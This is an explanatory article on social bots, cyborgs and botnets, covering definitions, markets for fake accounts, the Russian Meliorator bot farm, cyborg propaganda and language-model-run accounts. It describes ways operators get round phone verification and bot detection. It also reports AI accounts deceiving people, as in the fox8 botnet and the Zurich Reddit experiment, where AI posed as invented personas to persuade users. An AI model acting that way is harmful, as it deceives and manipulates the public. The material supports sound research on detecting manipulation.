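# How social bots, cyborgs and botnets amplify misinformation by exploiting human cognitive biases

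## What social bots, cyborgs and botnets are

Social bots are social media accounts whose posts or interactions are wholly or mainly automated. Cyborgs are accounts that combine automated and human activity. A botnet, in research on social media, is a group of accounts under common control that act together. Reports of such accounts in political debate have multiplied since about 2010. The main worry is amplification, meaning any activity that makes content reach more people than it otherwise would. People judge most of what they read quickly, relying on cognitive biases, which are systematic tendencies in judgement that save effort and can lead to error. Software can supply thousands of accounts cheaply, and a reader who sees that thousands of accounts have shared a claim may take the number as a sign that the claim is true.

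Social media users publish posts, which other users can like, reply to or repost to their own followers. Following an account means subscribing to its posts. On Twitter (now X), where most research on bots has taken place, users can follow accounts that don't follow them back. When Chu, Gianvecchio and colleagues examined the network in late 2009 for *Who is Tweeting on Twitter*, the singer Justin Timberlake had about 1.6 million followers and followed 39 accounts. The platform's ranking algorithm selects and orders the posts in each person's feed. *The Foundations of Cyber Social Agents* (Ng, 2026) describes social media in terms of users, content, interactions and this algorithm, and notes that the algorithm is the element the platform controls. Anyone who runs fake accounts can therefore target people directly, or target the algorithm so that it puts their posts in people's feeds.

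Researchers count a person as exposed to a post when it appears in their feed, whether or not they read it. Exposure is different from how much fake activity there is, whether people share it, and whether it changes what they believe or do. A large amount of fake activity may reach few people, since an account can post ten thousand times and have no followers.

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intention behind it. Disinformation is misinformation spread to deceive. Many writers, including Kermani, Mahdi Soltani and colleagues (2026) in *It is not all automated and false*, use "misinformation" only for honest error. The wider definition is more practical because the same false story often passes from a person who invented it to people who believe it, and an observer can seldom tell which of them wrote a given post.

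### Bots, botnets, sockpuppets and trolls

"Bot" is short for "robot". *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (Gorwa and Guilbeault, 2018) traces several meanings the word had before social media existed. In the 1990s it covered programs that chatted with people, simple characters in text-based online games, and crawlers, the scripts that download and index web pages for search engines. In the 2000s security researchers began to use it for a computer that a stranger controlled remotely through malicious software. A network of these computers was called a botnet, and its controller could use it to send spam or overwhelm a website with traffic. When automated accounts later spread on Twitter, "bot" came to refer to them.

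Older meanings of "bot" still cause confusion. People writing about social media sometimes open with estimates from security and hosting companies that bots generate more than half of all web traffic. Those estimates are not evidence about fake accounts because, as Gorwa and Guilbeault point out, the bots in question are crawlers and similar programs, which never interact with anyone on a social platform.

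"Botnet" also has two meanings. In the social media sense, it means many accounts run by one operator, which doesn't require infecting anyone's computer. The Social Science Research Council's *Automation*, a review of research on the subject, describes a botnet that posted in Arabic in 2012. It flooded hashtags (labels beginning with # that group posts by topic) about the Syrian civil war with unrelated material, so people who followed the topic found less about it.

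Security researchers often prefer "sybil" for one of several false identities under a single controller. They also write "socialbot" as one word, for an automated account with an invented identity that infiltrates a network of real users. Social scientists tend to write "social bot" as two words and use it more broadly.

A sockpuppet is a false identity that somebody uses to talk to other users, usually by hand. A troll is a person who posts to deceive or provoke, sometimes for pay and under a false identity, and a troll farm is an organisation that employs such people. In everyday speech, people blur these distinctions. Gorwa and Guilbeault report that Polish speakers, for example, generally use "troll" and "bot" interchangeably for manipulation, with or without software. "Inauthentic account" is a useful umbrella term for an account that misleads others about who runs it, whether or not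 it is automated.

### Why researchers disagree about what a bot is

*Do Social Bots Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Stieglitz, Brachten and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 103 papers on bot accounts and found conflicting definitions. Some researchers apply the term "social bot" to any account that an algorithm runs. Others use it only for those that imitate humans. A third group, mostly from computer security, defines social bots as adversaries, which excludes harmless ones.

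These positions lead to different classifications of spam bots. A crude spam bot sends out the same advertisement hundreds of times and is obviously automated. Stieglitz and colleagues (2017) exclude it from social bots because they take "social" to mean imitating human behaviour. Grimme, Preuss and colleagues (2017), in *Social Bots*, include it because they define a social bot as any fully or partly automatic agent that pursues a purpose by communicating in online media. Their definition also covers telephone assistants such as Siri, which have no social media account, but not the programs that tidy up Wikipedia articles, because those programs edit content without communicating.

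Definitions of social bots differ partly by discipline. *Exploring social bots* (2024) observes that computer scientists tend to stress technical characteristics, while social scientists stress social consequences. It defines a social bot as an account "automated enough" to produce content or interact with others, which is sensible but doesn't specify how much automation is enough.

Intent is the hardest of the three tests to apply, because an observer usually has to guess an account's purpose. The observer can sometimes establish automation from timing and software traces, and can judge imitation from the profile. Researchers still rely heavily on intent. Of the 103 papers that Stieglitz and colleagues read, 52 used the word "malicious" for certain bots or their behaviour, and 20 used "benign". Ng objects that definitions based on manipulation or impersonation confuse a technology with its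 harmful uses. Her definition requires only that an automated account create, distribute or collect content on a platform, or form and dissolve relationships there.

Her objection matters because benign bots are common. News organisations use them to post new articles. Others publish weather reports, traffic news or earthquake warnings, and researchers have built bots that recruit volunteers for campaigns against corruption in Latin America. Stieglitz and colleagues classify bots by intent (malicious, neutral or benign) and by imitation of humans (high, or low to none). An earthquake warning account is benign and low in imitation, while a bot that poses as an ordinary voter to fake public support is malicious and high in imitation. Joke-writing bots are neutral, and their profiles often identify them as bots, although their sentences could pass for human. The reviewers found few studies of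 benign or neutral bots that behave like people, and could not say whether such bots are rare or whether researchers have little interest in them.

Because researchers define "bot" differently, findings from different projects are hard to compare, as the Social Science Research Council review notes. If two teams study the same election debate, one might count every automated account, including newspapers' feeds, while the other counts only deceptive ones. Both would report a percentage of "bots". This is a good reason to define bots only by their automation. Researchers can then investigate separately whether a particular bot imitates a person and what its operator intends, and a count of bots does not imply how many of them do harm.

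### Who the account claims to be, and who writes its posts

Much of the confusion clears up when we ask separately whose identity an account presents and who or what composes its posts. *Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) uses these two questions to distinguish four kinds of political activity.

| | Software writes the posts | People write the posts |
|---|---|---|
| **False identity** | Botnet | Troll farm |
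| **Real identity** | Centrally scripted posting by real people | Grassroots action |

The lower left cell is the least familiar. Kunst and colleagues describe apps that send AI-written posts to real supporters, who publish them under their own names, a practice they call "cyborg propaganda". The accounts are genuine, but the audience wrongly assumes that the opinions arose independently. Supporters who hold identical signs at a rally also follow a script, but anyone can see that from the signs.

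The grid has no clear place for a weather bot that describes itself as one, because such a bot presents neither a false person nor a real one. It is better to ask whether an account is honest about who runs it, which puts the weather bot in the bottom row. The grid also leaves out coordination. One person with one sockpuppet does on a tiny scale what a troll farm does, and genuine activists often coordinate.

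Meta enforces rules against "coordinated inauthentic behaviour", which it defined in 2018 as groups of pages or people working together to mislead others about who they are or what they are doing. This definition does not require automation, so it covers paid staff as well as botnets. Kunst and colleagues, drawing on work by Rogers and Righetti, report that Meta has since narrowed the definition from people and organisations in general to "adversarial threat actors". A lot of concealed coordination by domestic campaigners may now fall outside it.

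### Two definitions of "cyborg"

The word "cyborg" originally meant a being that is part organism and part machine. Donna Haraway's essay *A Cyborg Manifesto* (1985), discussed in *Feeling Guilty Being a c(ai)borg* (2025), used the cyborg as a metaphor for the collapse of old divisions, such as those between human and machine or nature and culture. The word entered the study of automated accounts through computer security. Chu and colleagues took it from Jeff Yan's 2006 workshop paper, "Bot, cyborg and automated Turing test", and in 2010 defined cyborgs as "either bot-assisted humans or human-assisted bots", the definition most later writers repeat.

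They had in mind an everyday arrangement in which a person opens an account, sets a program to post headlines from a favourite news source, and logs in from time to time to write something and talk to friends. Many of the cyborgs they found belonged to companies, whose software published a steady stream of links while employees answered customers. To label an account as a cyborg, the researchers read its posts, usually 60 or more, and looked for evidence of both automated and human activity. They labelled 6,000 accounts, 2,000 each of humans, bots and cyborgs, and trained a classifier on half of them. They then ran it on 512,407 accounts, and it classified 48.7% as human, 37.5% as cyborg and 13.8% as bot.

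These proportions only roughly describe Twitter in 2009, because the researchers did not sample users at random. They gathered most of the accounts by following links outward from five starting points and added others that were posting at the time. The cyborg figure is the least reliable of the three. On the test accounts, the classifier recognised 949 of 1,000 humans and 937 of 1,000 bots, but only 828 of 1,000 cyborgs, mistaking the rest for humans or bots. It never confused a human with a bot. Chu and colleagues conceded that a strict policy could count cyborgs as bots and a loose one could count them as humans. Gorwa and Guilbeault likewise argue that nobody has established how much automation turns a person into a cyborg, or how much human attention turns a bot into one.

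A later definition avoids that question by measuring how an account's classification changes over time. In *Cyborgs for Strategic Communications on Social Media*, Ng summarises a 2024 study with Robertson and Carley that defines a cyborg as an account that a classifier labels as a bot at one time and as a human at another. The team collected English-language tweets about the coronavirus pandemic and the 2020 US elections over roughly a year, and kept the accounts that appeared in every round of collection, about 3.1 million. For each day, they used the classifier to compute a bot score from 0 to 1 for how bot-like each account appeared, with 0.70 or more meaning "bot". An account counted as a cyborg if its label flipped more than three times within a month and its score moved by at least 0.10, on average, at each flip.

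By this measure, about 16% of the accounts in the pandemic data and 21% of those in the election data were cyborgs. The team checked a sample by hand a year later. Activists ran 36% of the sample, and well-known people such as politicians and celebrities ran 27%. Twitter had suspended another 25%, and the rest were mostly accounts for marketing and similar purposes. One account in the sample belonged to a British politician and mixed reposts about vaccination centres with warm personal messages. There were cyborgs among both supporters and opponents of vaccination, and among both conservatives and liberals.

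The percentages deserve less weight than the descriptions of the accounts. Ng, Robertson and Carley set the threshold of three flips by looking at where the distribution tapered off, so the share of cyborgs depends largely on that choice. A movement of 0.10 is also small, and an account that drifts between 0.65 and 0.75 can qualify. More fundamentally, the method detects changes in a classifier's output, and how far that output can be trusted is a large question. The researchers acknowledge that some of the bot-like spells may be a social media manager reposting by hand. They would count such an account as a cyborg, while Chu and colleagues would count it as an ordinary human account. Conversely, an account that posts through blog software every morning and is used by a person to chat every evening fits the 2010 definition of a cyborg, but it might receive the same score every day, so the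 newer method could miss it.

The sample also favours the kind of account that the study found, because activists and public figures post about an election or a pandemic for months, while a throwaway account would have dropped out of the data. Even so, many people use software to spread a message under their own names, and the finding is a good reason not to presume that a half-automated account is deceptive.

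"Cyborg propaganda" is a third use of the word "cyborg". Kunst and colleagues apply the term to a whole system of coordination. Participants may never automate anything on their own accounts, because the software runs before the text reaches them.

### Hard cases

Gorwa and Guilbeault ask whether an account such as the BBC's, which posts automatically with occasional human oversight, is a bot or a cyborg. If automation is the test, the account is a bot, or a cyborg once an editor steps in often enough. It is not a social bot if the term requires imitating a person, since it does not try to pass as one. Under either definition it deceives nobody, which for most purposes matters more than its label.

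Someone who schedules posts with a tool such as TweetDeck is more sensibly classed as a human than as a cyborg. Under the two-question scheme, the identity is real and a person wrote the words, while the software only publishes them at the chosen time. Read literally, "bot-assisted human" would cover scheduling and make cyborgs of a large share of professional users. Celebrities would certainly be among them, since *An in-depth characterisation of Bots and Humans on Twitter* (2017) reports that popular celebrities use bot-like tools to manage their fans.

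The declared weather bot is easy by comparison. Software does everything, and the profile says so.

Clickworkers are people who earn small sums for liking, sharing or posting what a client wants. Gorwa and Guilbeault describe them as a workable substitute for automation, with the advantage that their behavior is human enough to get past spam filters and bot detectors. A clickworker may even use a genuine personal account, but still deceives other users about the motive, because they take a paid like for an opinion.

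The best-known mislabelled case is the Internet Research Agency, a troll farm run as a company near St Petersburg with links to the Russian government. It reportedly employed hundreds of people to write posts under invented profiles, and it bought advertising aimed at American voters around the 2016 presidential election. British and American journalists used "Russian bots" and "Russian trolls" interchangeably. Researchers have been careless too. Gorwa and Guilbeault cite an experiment whose "bots" were accounts that the experimenter operated by hand. The distinction matters for regulation. In 2018 legislators in California and in the US Senate proposed requiring platforms to label bot accounts. Read literally, such a rule would not cover accounts that employees operate by hand.

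In Turkey, attackers have instead used real people's accounts. The Social Science Research Council review describes software that gained access to compromised accounts and used them at intervals to push keywords onto Twitter's list of trending topics. Each account was part of a botnet for only a few minutes at a time. The owners, who had no part in the attack, otherwise used their accounts as usual, and both they and bot detectors could miss the intrusions.

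Automation, deception and coordination are thus separate properties, and each can occur alone. The weather bot is automated, but it deceives no one and operates alone. A man who praises his own restaurant under a false name deceives people without automation or accomplices. Trade union members who openly agree to post the same slogan at the same hour are coordinated, but they use neither automation nor deception. The properties can also combine in any way. The Internet Research Agency combined deception and coordination, using staff to write the posts, while a botnet that poses as a crowd of citizens has all three properties.

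Political manipulation can rely very little on social bots, cyborgs or botnets. Kermani and colleagues studied Persian-language Twitter in the first two months of the protests that followed the death of Mahsa Amini in Iran in September 2022. They identified 1,388 pro-regime accounts among those whose tweets had gained more than 1,000 likes in a day. Five coders examined the profiles and posts, classed about 18% of the accounts as suspicious and judged that about 84% were probably not part of a coordinated campaign. Most belonged to real people who supported the government, and their main tactic against the protesters was incivility, which they used more than falsehood. However, the sample contains only accounts whose tweets became popular, so it would have missed obscure bots that only liked or reposted those tweets. The study therefore cannot show how many of the likes and reposts came from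 real people.

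## How networks of fake and hired accounts are built and coordinated

Operators of account networks can register accounts in bulk, buy them from a dealer or recruit people who already have their own. *Online Influence Campaigns* (Musulan, Xia and colleagues, 2025) lists operators such as government agencies, political parties, private contractors, volunteers who support a cause and people who want to make money. It also cites an estimate, probably too low, that private firms won about $60 million in contracts for political manipulation between 2009 and 2020.

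### Where the accounts come from

Most large platforms text a one-time code to a user's phone number before opening an account. This makes it harder for one person to open hundreds of accounts, because few people have hundreds of phone numbers. Dealers get around this by running racks of SIM cards, receiving the codes and selling them to whoever is registering the accounts.

*Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), published in *Science*, introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of these codes for 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. A code cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia in the year to July 2025, but $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025). The researchers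 attribute the high prices to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo identification. Prices also vary by platform, with worldwide averages of $0.10 for X and Instagram, $0.11 for TikTok, $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp.

The Cambridge team also found that in the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp. It found no link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram. Telegram and WhatsApp accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, so an operator who wants to pass as a local needs a local number. On Facebook, an account registered in Russia can comment on an American election without most readers noticing. The researchers take the price rises as a sign of demand from influence operations. That is plausible, but the price data don't record what buyers do with the codes, and ordinary swindlers may also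 be busier before an election.

The price of a verification code is only a rough guide to the cost of an account, because some codes fail. When the Cambridge team tried to verify American Facebook accounts, codes from one big provider worked 21% of the time, while codes from another worked more than 90% of the time. Much of the difference depended on whether the providers used virtual phone numbers, which many platforms now block, or physical SIM cards.

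Operators can verify fake accounts for less money by using one phone number for several accounts. *Identity Amortization* (2026) reanalyses older prices from a study of Google accounts by Thomas and colleagues, in which a verification code cost $0.14 and a SIM card cost between $0.14 and $0.42. A code verifies one account, but 58% of the abusive accounts in that study belonged to groups of five or more that shared a number. Split across five accounts, even the most expensive SIM card costs about 8 cents per account. Some operators pay nothing by using disposable phone numbers, which websites offer so that people can receive texts without using their own phones. *Your Code is 0000* (2023) found that nearly 80% of messages to the disposable numbers it examined contained a one-time code, and that people mostly used the numbers to get around verification.

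### Winning real friends: the Facebook experiment

A new account has no friends or followers, so almost nobody sees its posts. For *The Socialbot Network* (2011), Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues tested how easily software could overcome this on Facebook. With approval from their university's ethics board, they created 102 accounts, 49 with male profiles and 53 with female ones, and wrote a central program to control them. The accounts posted random quotations as status updates. Each sent 25 friend requests a day, few enough to avoid Facebook's tests for automation.

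The bots first befriended one another, because people are more willing to accept someone who already has friends. They then sent requests to 5,053 randomly chosen users, 976 of whom (19.3%) accepted. After sending the requests, the bots dropped their ties to one another so that they no longer formed a tight cluster. Bots with female profiles had an acceptance rate of 22.3%, compared with 15.9% for those with male profiles.

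For the next six weeks the bots approached friends of the people who had accepted, and more than half of these said yes. The rate climbed with the number of mutual friends, to about 80% at the top. Over the eight weeks, users accepted 3,055 of 8,570 requests. (The paper's own figure for the later phase, 1,921 acceptances out of 3,517, is too low to produce that total. The Register (2011) reported 2,079, which does.)

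A mutual friend suggests that somebody else has already checked the stranger. But the 80% figure probably overstates the effect of mutual friends, because someone who shares many friends with a bot has friends who accept strangers, and may be just as willing to accept strangers without any mutual friends.

Facebook's security system blocked only 20 of the accounts, all with female profiles, because users had reported them as spam. In a pilot study, it had blocked 14 of 15 bots that lacked the initial friendships and status updates, which suggests that this ordinary behaviour helped the later bots avoid being blocked. The experiment did not test persuasion, because the bots had nothing to promote, but it measured their access to users' data. Among users who accepted a friend request, the share whose email address the bots could see rose from 2.4% before they connected to 71.8% afterwards.

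### Half a million accounts that hardly spoke

Boshmaf's bots had to befriend real users, but bots sold as followers don't, because few people check who follows a celebrity or a politician. The largest botnets that researchers have described in detail seem to have been used to sell followers.

Echeverria and Zhou (2017), in *Discovery, Retrieval, and Analysis of the 'Star Wars' Botnet in Twitter*, found the botnet by accident. In early 2015 they drew a 1% random sample of Twitter's account numbers, which gave them about 6 million accounts set to English, and mapped where those accounts had tweeted from. The map showed two rectangles with straight edges, one over North America and one over Europe. Tweets were spread thinly and evenly inside them, including over open sea and desert. The researchers read the tweets from the uninhabited places and found that many were incomplete sentences from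 *Star Wars* novels.

They traced these tweets to 3,244 accounts, whose account numbers fell within a narrow range. They trained a classifier on the vocabulary of 3,000 of the bots and 9,000 ordinary users, and ran it on similar accounts in that range. It identified 356,957 bots. Their operator had registered them between 20 June and 14 July 2013, and had apparently given half of their tweets false locations to make the bots look like people in Europe and America.

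None of the bots had tweeted more than 11 times or had more than 10 followers, and 91% of the follower links led back to other bots in the network. Although the network produced a huge amount of fake activity, hardly any people can have seen its tweets. The bots look uniform partly because Echeverria and Zhou discarded every account above those tweet and follower limits before running the classifier, so they would have missed any more active or more widely followed members of the same network.

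The bots were most likely created to be sold. Dealers charge more for older accounts, and thousands of the bots followed the same few users outside the botnet, one of whom had 15,955 bot followers. Echeverria and Zhou infer that these users, or somebody acting for them, had bought followers, but they have no record of a sale. They also warn that the operator could have reactivated the bots at any time to send spam or political messages. Twitter had not removed the bots more than three years after they were created.

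The bots also tweeted only in the first few minutes after registration. In *Discovery of the Twitter Bursty Botnet*, Echeverria, Besel and Zhou (2017) looked for other accounts that did the same and found a second botnet with more than 500,000 members, which they hold directly responsible for a large spam attack in 2012. Creating accounts in batches saves an operator labour, but it leaves a pattern in timing that is visible only across many accounts.

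### Buying likes, comments and views

Most customers choose a package on a website, such as 100 likes or 1,000 views, and the provider's accounts deliver it, so the customers never handle a botnet themselves. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga, has repeatedly bought such packages since 2019 to test how platforms respond.

In the latest round, reported in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) published 126 non-political posts from 28 fake accounts of their own between September and November 2025 and bought engagement for them. They identified 30,011 accounts that delivered it. The posts received 37,814 likes, 27,653 views, 17,553 comments and 16,025 shares. The report gives the same cost, €252, for this engagement and for a separate test with advertisements, so the exact figure is uncertain, but it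 was clearly small. On X, €10 was enough to buy 156,000 views.

The researchers also recorded the market price of a fake account on each platform and what happened to the accounts and engagement they had identified.

| Platform | Price of one account (euro cents) | Accounts removed after five weeks | Engagement still online after four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 8.6 | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 0.8 | 22% | 84% |
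| TikTok | 7.2 | 4% | 68% or 83% (the report gives both) |
| X | 1.3 | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 6.7 | 55% | 56% |
| VKontakte | 71.5 | 96% | 70% |
| Bluesky | 11.6 | 55% | 100% |

In 2025, platforms removed an average of 50.4% of the accounts, up from about 13% in the 2024 round. Providers also delivered more slowly, supplying about 76.5% of an order within 72 hours, down from about 96%. The improvement was uneven, though, and removing an account does not necessarily remove the engagement it produced. VKontakte, the Russian network, deleted nearly all the accounts but left most of their likes and comments in place. Even when a platform does remove the engagement, it may do so after the post has reached its audience.

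Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues also looked at what else the accounts had promoted. Most of it was commercial, including a great deal of cryptocurrency fraud. Some accounts followed Indian politicians or pages hostile to Argentina's president, Javier Milei, and others boosted videos that praised China's armed forces. Clients may have paid for this political activity, but the researchers could not see who had paid, and bots may also follow well-known accounts to look normal.

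The providers' known income is modest. Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit traced cryptocurrency payments to addresses linked to four of them. One provider that the researchers labelled Russian had received about $265,000 over 26 months, and one they labelled British had received about $124,000 over 28 months. These are minimum figures, because the unit could fully trace only four of the experiment's ten payments and a provider can use several addresses. The Russian provider's income fell sharply after the election year of 2024, which is weak evidence of political demand because it comes from only one provider.

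### Inside a Russian bot farm

A political network that has to spread a story needs accounts that do different jobs, unlike a bought package, in which interchangeable accounts provide one kind of activity. The best view of this division of labour comes from a law enforcement case. In July 2024, the U.S. Department of Justice announced in *Justice Department Leads Efforts Among Federal, International, and Private Sector Partners* (2024) that it had seized two domains and searched 968 accounts on X, which it attributed to a Russian "bot farm".

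According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the project began at RT, the Russian state broadcaster, whose managers wanted ways to distribute material beyond television. RT's then deputy editor-in-chief organised the software's development, and his colleagues started buying servers and other infrastructure in April 2022. In early 2023 an officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, set up a private intelligence organisation with the Kremlin's approval and money. The officer and the organisation's members, who included RT employees, had access to the bot farm. This account comes from affidavits that investigators submitted to obtain warrants, and a judge considers such affidavits without hearing the other side.

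The FBI's *State-Sponsored Russian Media Leverages Meliorator Software for Foreign Malign Influence Activity* (2024), published jointly with other American, Canadian and Dutch agencies, analyzes the Meliorator software. An operator worked from a control panel with two main tabs. The operator chose a type of person under "souls", and the software filled in a name, location, biography and political outlook. The operator then used "thoughts" to choose what a persona or a whole group of personas would do, such as reposting a video or commenting on someone else's post.

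The FBI advisory describes three types of account, each with a fixed role:

- Accounts with full profiles, including AI-generated photographs and a line about their politics, posted and spread most of the material.
- Accounts with almost empty profiles liked what others had already shared.
- Accounts with personas assembled from data gathered online built up followers through frequent activity. They looked the most genuine, and they repeated disinformation from both bots and real users.

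Dividing the work this way saves effort because accounts that only like posts don't need convincing profiles. The operator can save those for accounts that people might inspect. The personas mostly followed accounts with more than 100,000 followers, where one more follower attracts no attention, and they generally avoided private messages, which would have required answers in real time.

The operators used the two domains to register accounts. A domain's owner can create any number of email addresses on it, so the operators could receive X's verification emails on their own server, where the software read the codes automatically. The software also connected each persona to the internet through an IP address in the country where the persona supposedly lived. But it gave every account the same browser identification, which investigators could look for.

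In October and November 2023, a supposed resident of Minneapolis posted a video in which Vladimir Putin described parts of Poland, Ukraine and Lithuania as gifts from Russian forces. Another persona replied to a candidate for US federal office with a Putin video about the war in Ukraine. The videos were conventional propaganda, and the new element was the invented Americans who shared them. The authorities called the bot farm "AI-enhanced", but the use of AI they document most clearly is the creation of the profiles.

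The case is strong evidence that a state built such a system, but it provides no evidence that the system worked. Neither the press release nor the advisory includes a figure for how many people saw the posts. X suspended a significant number of the accounts before the government acted and the rest afterwards.

### From closed clusters to other people's conversations

Botnets also differ in whom their accounts connect with. The *Star Wars* bots' followers were mostly other bots in the same network, and many commercial bots still form closed clusters like this. For the NATO centre's 2026 report, the detection company Cyabra compared data on fake accounts from 2018–2023 with data from 2024–2025. In the older pattern, the accounts post on their own pages, add hashtags and boost one another, which generates a lot of activity but reaches few people. In the newer pattern, they comment under posts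 by journalists, influencers and politicians, who already have an audience.

A network of the newer type can be much smaller because its accounts join conversations that already have an audience. They also link groups of users who would otherwise have little contact, so they can spread a claim from one community to another, which a closed cluster cannot do. Cyabra attributes the change to AI that finds suitable conversations and writes comments to match them. The company sells tools for finding such accounts and used its own system to identify them, so its description of the trend needs independent confirmation.

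The timing of posts has changed in a similar way. In a crude network, many accounts post the same thing within minutes. This may push a topic onto a trending list, but it is easy to spot. The newer accounts Cyabra describes post a little at a time over long periods and vary their wording.

### Cyborg propaganda

The Russian operators had to invent American personas, but an organiser with enough supporters can use real people instead, a method called cyborg propaganda. In the workflow that Kunst and colleagues describe, the organiser enters an instruction at a central hub, for example to oppose a new tax bill. A language model turns it into thousands of different posts, using each supporter's background and past posts to imitate that person's style. The supporters receive the drafts on their phones and approve or edit them before posting. Software monitors which posts do well, and the organiser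 adjusts the next instruction accordingly.

Campaigners have long asked supporters to post when prompted, but mass participation used to mean copied text, and thousands of identical posts are easy to recognise. Rewording each post removes that clue, and the main difficulty is now finding people to take part. Kunst and colleagues point out that this gives organisers a reason to collect data on supporters' friends and neighbours, including their political leanings, to recruit more participants.

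It is less clear than the description suggests how much of this already happens, because Kunst and colleagues assembled the workflow from several products and the evidence for each is different. Volunteers used one of these, an app called Act.IL, to amplify political messages. The Digital Forensic Research Lab analysed the app in 2019, and it operated until 2022. It shows that people will take part in centrally directed posting, but it predates the AI rewriting. Leaked documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy describe a system that profiles political targets and generates content at scale, with campaigns aimed at Hong Kong's protest movement in 2020 and Taiwan's election in 2024. This is evidence of automated propaganda but, as Kunst and colleagues summarise it, the system does not involve real supporters who post under their own names.

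LogiVote comes closest to the full model. According to investigative reporting by White (2026), it writes unique comments for users to post from their own accounts and has confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. Rory White, a journalist at Canada's National Observer, also co-wrote Kunst's paper, so the two are not independent sources. Other products are known mainly from their advertising. Greenfly offers to "synchronize an army of advocates to amplify your message". Kunst and colleagues rightly treat such material as evidence of what vendors say they can do. No one has yet shown whether the rewritten posts pass for a supporter's own voice or persuade anybody.

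People who consider the practice manipulative object mainly to the hidden organiser, who chooses the view, the wording and the timing without readers' knowledge. The supporters also give something up, because they approve opinions they might otherwise have formed and expressed themselves.

The opposing argument is that citizens who don't coordinate are easy to ignore. Residents who object to a company's plans must compete for attention with paid advertising and professional influencers, and posting together may get them noticed. Drafting help is most useful to people who have a firm opinion but write badly. Under an authoritarian government, simultaneous posts could also protect dissidents, since police can arrest one critic more easily than thousands. On this view, participants are like trade union members, who give up some individual voice for collective strength.

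Kunst and colleagues accept that the second reading could be right, but only if poor groups can use the tools on the same terms as rich ones, participants can find out who wrote and paid for the instruction, participants can substantially change the drafts, and the organiser is publicly accountable. They conclude that commercial systems fail all four conditions. This conclusion is too broad for the evidence, because it covers a composite of several products and the paper acknowledges elsewhere that users can edit the drafts they receive. Knowing who is behind the instruction seems the most important condition, and it should extend to the audience. A residents' group that openly announced its campaign would keep most of the benefits of coordination without misleading anyone. Disclosure is harder for dissidents, because a named organiser may be arrested.

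## What language models change in running fake accounts

A language model is a program that has learned patterns from huge amounts of text and can write new text in response to an instruction, or prompt. OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in November 2022, let people use one without technical skills. Operators of fake accounts can use these models to automate writing, replying and staying in character, which previously required people.

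### What older bots could not do

A language model can word the same claim differently for every account, as in cyborg propaganda. Older bots could follow, like and repost on command, but they could publish only text that somebody had prepared, so operators often gave many accounts the same message. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* calls such efforts "CopyPasta" campaigns and cites #StopTheSteal, the slogan of people who disputed the result of the 2020 US presidential election. The *Star Wars* bots posted varied text, but it consisted of fragments of novels and carried no message.

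A language model can read a discussion and write a relevant reply within seconds. A script can answer a keyword with a stock phrase, but it can't follow an argument. The Russian bot farm exposed in 2024, for example, generally avoided private messages.

To be convincing, a fake account's new posts have to fit what it has said before. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) showed how software can do this by imitating real Reddit and Telegram users with language models that anyone can download. One model read up to ten of a user's past conversations and wrote a short description of the person, including the topics they liked and disliked. The software then found the five past discussions most similar to a new one, and a second model wrote the reply that the user might have written. The imitations were slightly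 shorter than the real messages (136 characters on average, against 156) and contained far fewer links. Existing detectors of AI text did only modestly better than guessing, but detectors trained on these imitations did much better.

Operators could always get these abilities by hiring people. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* notes that the Internet Research Agency needed a team of 400 to publish almost 1,000 items a week at its height in 2016. Language models mainly reduce the labour, so a small group can attempt an operation that once required a troll farm.

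### AI-written accounts on Twitter and Reddit

The first well-documented botnet of this kind was discovered because its operator carelessly let it post ChatGPT's refusals, which in early versions often included the words "as an AI language model". *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) describes a search of Twitter for that phrase, which found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts. In a sample of 100 accounts, about three quarters seemed to belong to people who were sharing ChatGPT's answers. But some of the others kept linking to the same three dubious news sites. Yang and Menczer traced 1,140 accounts that did so and named the botnet "fox8" after one of the sites.

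The fox8 accounts promoted cryptocurrency and used selfies stolen from other people. They followed one another and split their activity fairly evenly between original tweets, replies and reposts. Most were more than seven years old, which is consistent with dealers charging more for older accounts. Botometer, a widely used bot classifier, rated almost all of them as human.

Yang and Menczer also sorted 1,205 tweets in which the accounts had revealed that they used a language model. About 81% were refusals to write harmful or hostile material, and 12% were replies to requests that the model could not carry out, such as looking up a tweet. These figures don't show what the botnet usually posted, because hostile prompts are the most likely to produce a refusal. The accounts averaged 74 followers, so fox8 is evidence that operators use AI, but not that it gets them an audience. Yang and Menczer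 also suspect that the botnet was less autonomous than it looked, with a simple program deciding when each account would tweet, reply or repost, and ChatGPT only writing the text.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. The researchers did not tell users that they were testing whether AI accounts could win arguments with them. In some comments, the AI posed as an invented character, such as a male rape victim or a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. For some replies, a second model first guessed the other person's age, gender and politics from their past posts.

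Forum members award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. The researchers reported in a draft that the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the rate of human ones, and that no user had voiced a suspicion that AI wrote the comments. The comparison is loose because the human comments were not part of a randomised trial, and people who post on the forum have asked to be persuaded. Still, the experiment shows that AI accounts could take part in a demanding conversation for months.

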